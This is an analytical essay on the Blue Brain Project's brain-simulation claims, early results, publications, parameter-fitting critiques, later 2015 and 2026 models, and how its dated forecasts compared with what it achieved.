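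The first column was poorly suited to most of this. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine-producing cells deep in the midbrain, and a neocortical column contains none of these cells. Many drugs also act on chemical processes inside cells, which a cellular-level model leaves out. *Blue Brain*, an online collection that includes a November 2007 article from MIT Technology Review, reports that simulated drug tests would require a molecular-level model. Researchers could imitate a drug that blocks an ion channel by lowering the channel's conductance, but they would need to know beforehand how strongly the drug blocks it.

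Another problem with the psychiatric claims is that autism and depression involve behaviour and feelings. Even if researchers found a fault that made the column fire abnormally, they would still have to show that it caused the symptoms.

Before the launch, according to Lehrer, Markram compared Blue Brain to the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Some scientists found the comparison ridiculous, and others dismissed it as self-promotion. The comparison makes sense as a description of how to organise research, with large teams producing standardised data for everyone to use. But researchers can't measure how complete a brain model is in the way they can count how many of a genome's letters they have read.

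Markram later said in Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part One* that mapping the brain "is not the same kind of challenge" as mapping the genome, because researchers must map many levels, the interactions between them, and how they vary with age, sex and disease. The project's FAQ still mentions the genome project, but only to illustrate how much money and time a large undertaking takes, citing $3 billion and 13 years for a first draft.

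### Consciousness

Graham-Rowe wrote at the launch that the model might shed light on perception, memory "and perhaps even consciousness". Markram ended the 2006 article by saying he hoped the model would "generate new theories of consciousness". *Growing a Brain in Switzerland* (Dworschak, 2007) reported that the researchers promised new insights into the sources of consciousness. None of these statements requires the simulation itself to be conscious.

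In Seed, Lehrer quotes Markram as calling consciousness "just a massive amount of information being exchanged" by brain cells. Markram said he didn't know why a precise model of that information would not produce a conscious mind. He planned to put a simulated rat brain into a robot and work out how its sensations corresponded to the voltages in its neurons. The computer could then turn the voltages into a film of what the rat experienced.

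Lehrer contrasts this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that physical facts about the brain cannot explain what an experience is like. Markram's film would not answer Nagel's objection, because it could show what information the simulated brain contained but not whether that brain experienced anything. Markram assumed that the exchange of information is enough for consciousness, whatever system carries it out. Philosophers disagree about this, and even a perfect simulation might not settle the question, because both sides could expect the simulation to behave like a real brain.

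Lehrer also reports that Markram admitted a scaled-up model might not be conscious. Markram said this would be "just as interesting, perhaps even more interesting", because scientists would then have to ask what was missing. There is no known second source for these words, but Markram told Kushner something similar about three years later. He believed that consciousness emerges when a system becomes complex enough, but found it "really difficult to say" how much detail was necessary, and thought the project might find out.

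The project's later FAQ states that simulating consciousness "never has been" a goal and that the media often focused on it. The 2006 article supports the first claim, since Markram did not list a conscious simulation among his aims. But Markram also contributed to the media's focus by discussing the possibility with interviewers and encouraging their interest. The FAQ also notes that simulating consciousness is not the same as being conscious, a distinction Markram did not make in his remarks in Seed.

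### The early critics

The best-known criticism came from Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute in California. According to Lehrer, he declared that Blue Brain was "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Only Lehrer's article and copies of it contain these words. If Sejnowski did say this, he was not rejecting detailed simulation in general, since Markram's 2006 article cites five papers he co-wrote as examples of earlier work with detailed neurons. Sejnowski later became much more optimistic and predicted that artificial brains would soon arrive. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not*, the science writer John Horgan disputes this prediction and notes that Sejnowski presented Blue Brain as one of two projects representing the state of the art.

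Boston University reported in 2006 that some critics thought it impossible to model the brain's 100 billion neurons accurately, and that others said too little was known at the molecular level about how cells in the cortex connect. Markram agreed that much more data was needed, but replied that building the model would help to organise and speed up the research. "We don't know everything, but we know enough to begin," he said, and he thought he had "the key building blocks" for a cortical column.

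That answers the claim that the project should wait, but not the doubt that its results would be accurate. Scientists often start with incomplete models and improve them, but to learn from one, they need to know which values were measured, which were guessed, and whether the model's behaviour would change if the guesses were wrong.

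## What did the first simulations show, and were the forecasts met?

The project reported a first column more than once. In his February 2006 article, Markram wrote that a first version of the Blue Column, with 10,000 neurons, already existed and had run, and that the time-consuming part was refining and calibrating it. According to the Blue Brain Project's timeline, however, the team generated its first model of a column that summer, using simplified neurons. On 26 November 2007, the project announced that it had completed an initial model of the rat column, which ended its first phase.

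The summer 2006 and November 2007 dates are compatible, since the team could have connected simplified neurons first and added the detail later. The February claim is harder to reconcile with them. Markram may have been describing a test of the software, because he reported in the same article that both simulation programs could already handle tens of thousands of complex neurons. Such a test needs many neurons but not realistic wiring. This is only a guess, because he gave no details of the February version. In May he told an audience at Boston University that the column would take up to two more years, so whatever existed in February was far from finished.

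The column described as "completed" in 2007 was not final either. According to the timeline, posters at a 2012 conference presented "a first reconstruction of the rat cortical column", and Markram called the version published in 2015 a first draft. Lehrer wrote that the project took less than two years to simulate a column accurately, but nearly 29 months passed between 1 July 2005 and the November 2007 announcement.

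### What the column did

Lehrer described a column of about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, or 3,000 per neuron. A July 2009 Wall Street Journal article gave 10 million connections. Both figures could be right, because two connected neurons usually share several synapses.

Lehrer reported about 400 compartments per neuron, close to the 350 in the project's slides. Markram had written in a 2006 article that an accurate model needed "tens of thousands", more than his software could handle. The lower number may be adequate, since adding compartments stops helping once neighbouring ones have nearly the same voltage, but it is far less detail than the article led readers to expect.

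The team stimulated the column with electrical impulses designed to resemble those in a real rat's brain. After a few impulses, clusters of connected neurons began to fire in close synchrony. Markram told Lehrer that this was "entirely spontaneous", meaning nobody had programmed the pattern.

Lehrer went further and wrote that the cells were "wiring themselves together" and that dendrites reached out to each other. This is very unlikely, because the software fixed every neuron's shape and position before the simulation began, and the published method included no way for dendrites to grow.

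Synchronous firing is also weak evidence that the column was realistic. EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) quotes the researcher Eilif Muller on the same problem in the later, larger model it announced. Early simulations of that model produced synchronised bursts, which resembled activity in sleep and differed greatly from activity in awake animals. Firing became more irregular when the team lowered the calcium around the neurons to the level in awake animals and included its effect on synapses. Nobody reported whether the 2007 column had the same fault.

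The comparisons with real tissue are just as hard to assess. MIT Technology Review reported in November 2007 that the team had simulated particular stimuli, compared the results with biological experiments, and gone back to the laboratory to fill gaps in its knowledge. The magazine concluded that the column appeared to behave like its biological counterpart. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the same areas lit up in the model as in a real rat's brain. Neither article gave a measure of how close the match was or a threshold for success.

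Felix Schürmann, the project manager, told Lehrer that the simulation was beginning to give better results than an experiment: "We get the same data, but with less noise and human error." Less noise does not necessarily make the results more accurate, because some of the variation in recordings comes from the neurons themselves, and a model that removes it leaves out part of their real behavior.

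### What the team published

The timeline lists two papers for 2007 and 2008. Markram's HFSP Journal article discusses whether columns have fixed locations, and *A Novel Multiple Objective Optimization Framework for Constraining Conductance-Based Neuron Models* (Druckmann, Banitt and colleagues, 2007) describes how to choose a model neuron's ion channels. Neither reports how the whole column behaved, so the public learned about that mostly from journalists.

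Measuring a neuron's channels directly is, as Druckmann and colleagues put it, "not a trivial task to say the least", so they worked backwards from recordings of how neurons fire. Real neurons respond a little differently each time, even to an identical input, so the method measures a model's error against that natural variation:

error = |model's value − average recorded value| / standard deviation of the recordings

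Suppose recorded neurons fire 20 times per second on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A model that fires 26 times per second has an error of 1.5 standard deviations. The method calculates separate errors for features such as the firing rate and the width of each voltage jump, so that a very good firing rate can't hide a badly shaped voltage jump. A search program then tries many combinations of channel densities, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to produce new candidates.

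*Statistical Emulation of Neural Simulators*, a later paper that summarises the method, reports an excellent fit for two electrical classes of interneuron. That is a solid result, but the column needed more than 30 types of interneuron as well as its pyramidal neurons. The search also produced many different models that matched the same recordings. Druckmann and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a realistic network needs varied neurons. However, matching the recordings doesn't establish which of the models, if any, has the same channels as the real cell.

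### Could so many parameters fit anything?

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any recording, even if it doesn't work like the tissue. Critics thought Blue Brain's column, with its millions of compartments, had far too many such numbers. Schürmann told Lehrer that experiments heavily constrained the team, and that these critics "assume that we can just input whatever we want until the output looks good".

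The size of the model exaggerates the problem. Kumbhar and colleagues count about 20,000 equations per neuron in the project's 2015 model, and more than 600 million in all, but many of them use the same measured constants, so the modeller has fewer than 600 million choices to make.

Schürmann's reply is convincing for the parts of the model but less so for the circuit as a whole. If recordings determine the strength of a synapse, the team can't freely change it to improve the circuit's behaviour. But Lehrer also describes the team comparing the circuit with experiments and then "tweaking the software to make it more realistic". The accounts from 2007 and 2008 do not separate the experiments used for these adjustments from those used as tests.

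In a later paper from the project, *Statistical connectivity provides a sufficient foundation for specific functional connectivity* (2012), Hill, Wang and colleagues tested one part of the method in a way that left very little room for adjustment. They placed 298 reconstructed neurons independently and at random in a model circuit, recorded where axons happened to touch dendrites, and compared these places with the positions of synapses in real tissue. For nine types of connection, they found that random placement predicted an average of 74% of the distribution of synapse locations.

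This supports the project's idea of deriving wiring from the shapes of neurons. It also suggests that the team didn't need to shift and rotate neurons as much as Markram planned in 2006. But the study examined where synapses sit on a neuron, a much narrower question than how a circuit behaves. About a quarter of the distribution remained unexplained, and for some types of connection the mismatch suggested that chemical signals guide the branches.

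*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the first full test, a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. According to EPFL's announcement, the software found more than 600 million places where branches touched and removed those that broke any of five rules of connectivity, leaving about 6% as synapses. The model's connection statistics closely matched measurements that the team had not used to build it, some from other laboratories. The simulated circuit also reproduced several patterns that other researchers had seen in living brains, such as precisely timed firing sequences in groups of three neurons.

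Markram and colleagues wrote that the simulations reproduced experiments "without parameter tuning". The calcium change complicates this claim, because the team made it after seeing that the circuit behaved wrongly. The new level came from measurements, but other measured values might have had similar effects.

The 2015 model also suggests that the original column, which the project declared complete in 2007, had far too few neurons. A cylinder with the dimensions in the 2006 article has a volume of about 0.29 cubic millimetres, and EPFL gives the volume of the 2015 tissue as about a third of a cubic millimetre. The newer model had about three times as many neurons in nearly the same space. The total number of synapses changed much less, so each neuron had about 1,200 on average, compared with 3,000 in 2007.

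### The 2026 papers

In January 2026 *eLife* published two papers on a model with 4.2 million neurons, about 140 times larger than the 2015 model. It covers eight regions of the rat's somatosensory cortex. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, give the best answer so far to the objection about parameters. Their rule was that once they had fitted a value at one biological level, they would not change it to improve the network's behaviour. This left ten adjustable numbers for the network. Nine set the strength of the input that groups of neurons would normally receive from elsewhere in the brain, and one set how noisy that input was.

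They made at least one exception, choosing the synapse strength for a pathway from the thalamus to layer 5 partly because of the firing rates that the network later produced.

In the first simulations, the network produced no activity. Isbister and colleagues estimated that the full model was missing about twice as many synapses as it contained, because the neurons that would send signals through them lay outside the modelled tissue. A piece made of seven columns was missing about seven times as many as it contained. A single column on its own, like the one in 2007, must also have lacked most of its normal input.

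The team adjusted the artificial input until each group of neurons fired at a chosen fraction of the rates recorded in living animals, so the average firing rates do not test the model. Its responses to stimulation are better evidence. The researchers simulated the flick of a whisker under 72 combinations of settings, and 21 passed a first comparison with the timing of responses in rats. They also recreated experiments from other laboratories, with mixed results. In one, the model reproduced the main effects of activating a class of interneurons, but a second class did not respond to visual contrast as it had in the original study.

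In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) compared the model's wiring with an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex. The shapes and positions of neurons were enough to explain where one major class of interneuron forms its synapses. Two other classes were more selective than the model predicted, so the 2012 finding does not hold for every type of cell.

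The model still leaves out glia and the direct electrical junctions between some neurons. Where rat measurements were missing, the team used data from mice, from adult animals and from other areas of the cortex. Isbister and colleagues note that this is normal in the field but that they can't always predict its effects.

### The forecasts

Markram made most of his dated forecasts in the 2006 article. The two from 2008 come from Lehrer's profile, so they need the same caution as its other quotations.

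| Date | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | A highly accurate column | 2008 | Initial model in November 2007, "first draft" in 2015 |
| February 2006 | A detailed model of the neocortex | 2011 | Eight regions of rat cortex, published in 2026 |
| February 2006 | A molecular-level model of a column | 2011 | In 2022 the project reported software for molecular simulations of whole single neurons |
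| February 2006 | A cellular-level model of an entire brain | 2016 | No results listed when the project ended in 2024 |
| May 2006 | The rat column, in up to two more years | 2008 | Initial model in November 2007 |
| March 2008 | A complete rat brain | 2010 | Not achieved |
| March 2008 | A complete human brain on one machine | 2018 | Not achieved |

The project met its deadline for the column only if an initial working version counts, and it missed the larger targets by many years. Markram was cautious in parts of the 2006 article, where he called the neocortex model "feasible" within five years and allowed that he might be wrong by "a decade or two". In Boston three months later, he said the project would probably "outlive all of us" and that the human brain model might not be finished in our lifetime. By 2008 he was giving dates again, and the one he gave Lehrer was more ambitious.

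The closest the project came to a whole neocortex was a statistical model of the connections in a mouse neocortex, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. Reimann, Gevaert and colleagues published it in 2019 in *A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*. They offered it as a basis for simulations but did not simulate its activity. In 2025 a different group, which included the Allen Institute in Seattle, simulated a whole mouse cortex of about nine million compartment-based neurons on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

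When the 2015 model appeared, EPFL's president, Patrick Aebischer, said of its scientists, "They delivered what they promised." His statement is fair for the column, although it came late, but not for the forecast of an entire brain by 2016.

### How the project ended

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*, a summary of the results, describes the mission as complete because the team had developed "all the main algorithms" for building accurate digital copies of the brain. It lists algorithms for placing cells, growing their branches, connecting them, and simulating anything from one neuron to a whole mouse brain. It also cites 18 million lines of code and about 300 peer-reviewed papers, though the same page also gives a count of 245 papers and preprints. An independent foundation took over in 2025 to help other researchers use the tools.

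These results are substantial, and many outside scientists can use them. But developing algorithms is an easier goal than the one Markram set in 2006, which was to simulate mammalian brains accurately and study how intelligence emerges in them. The summary gives no findings from a simulation of a whole mouse brain, and its list does not include the human brain.

### The millionfold gap

In 2006 Markram treated the human brain mainly as a computing problem. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, a million times the 100,000 that he thought EPFL's Blue Gene could simulate in detail, so he reasoned that computing power had to grow a millionfold. He expected three improvements to close the gap:

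- More efficient software could reduce the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000.
- Chips with reconfigurable circuits could increase speed by up to 100 times.
- Chips designed specifically to solve NEURON's equations could add another factor of 10 to 100.

Multiplying these gives between 100,000 and 10 million. Markram concluded that simulating the human brain could be possible in principle "even with current technology".

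The estimate was optimistic in several ways. The low end of the range is ten times too small, even with the full hundredfold gain from reconfigurable chips. The estimate also started from the 100,000 neurons Markram thought the machine could hold, while the column had only 10,000. Starting from 10,000 would require a ten-millionfold increase, which only the best case would provide. And if the software gain came mostly from using the computer's full capacity, as Markram implied, the existing programs must have left at least 99% of that capacity unused.

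Electricity was another obstacle. Markram told Lehrer that powering a human brain simulation on existing chips would cost about $3 billion a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy a constant 3.4 gigawatts. A million copies of the Lausanne machine would have drawn 89 gigawatts, so he must have assumed much more efficient hardware or a less demanding model.

In 2022 the world's fastest computer passed 1,000 petaflops, the top of the range that Charles Peck of IBM had estimated in 2005 would be needed to simulate a human brain. But Blue Brain ended in 2024 without a human brain model.

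Lehrer quotes Markram as saying in 2008, "What is holding us back now are the computers." The shortage of data was at least as serious. Reimann, King and colleagues wrote in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits* (2015) that experimenters had characterised only a handful of the neocortex's thousands of types of connection. The team had to infer the rest from general rules, and a faster computer can't show whether those inferences are right. Simulating a whole brain would require the same work for every region, many of them much less studied than the rat's somatosensory cortex.

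The size of the 2015 model also suggests that computing power was not the main cause of delay. By then the project had replaced its supercomputer twice. Yet the model had 31,000 neurons, less than a third of the number Markram had said the first Blue Gene could handle.
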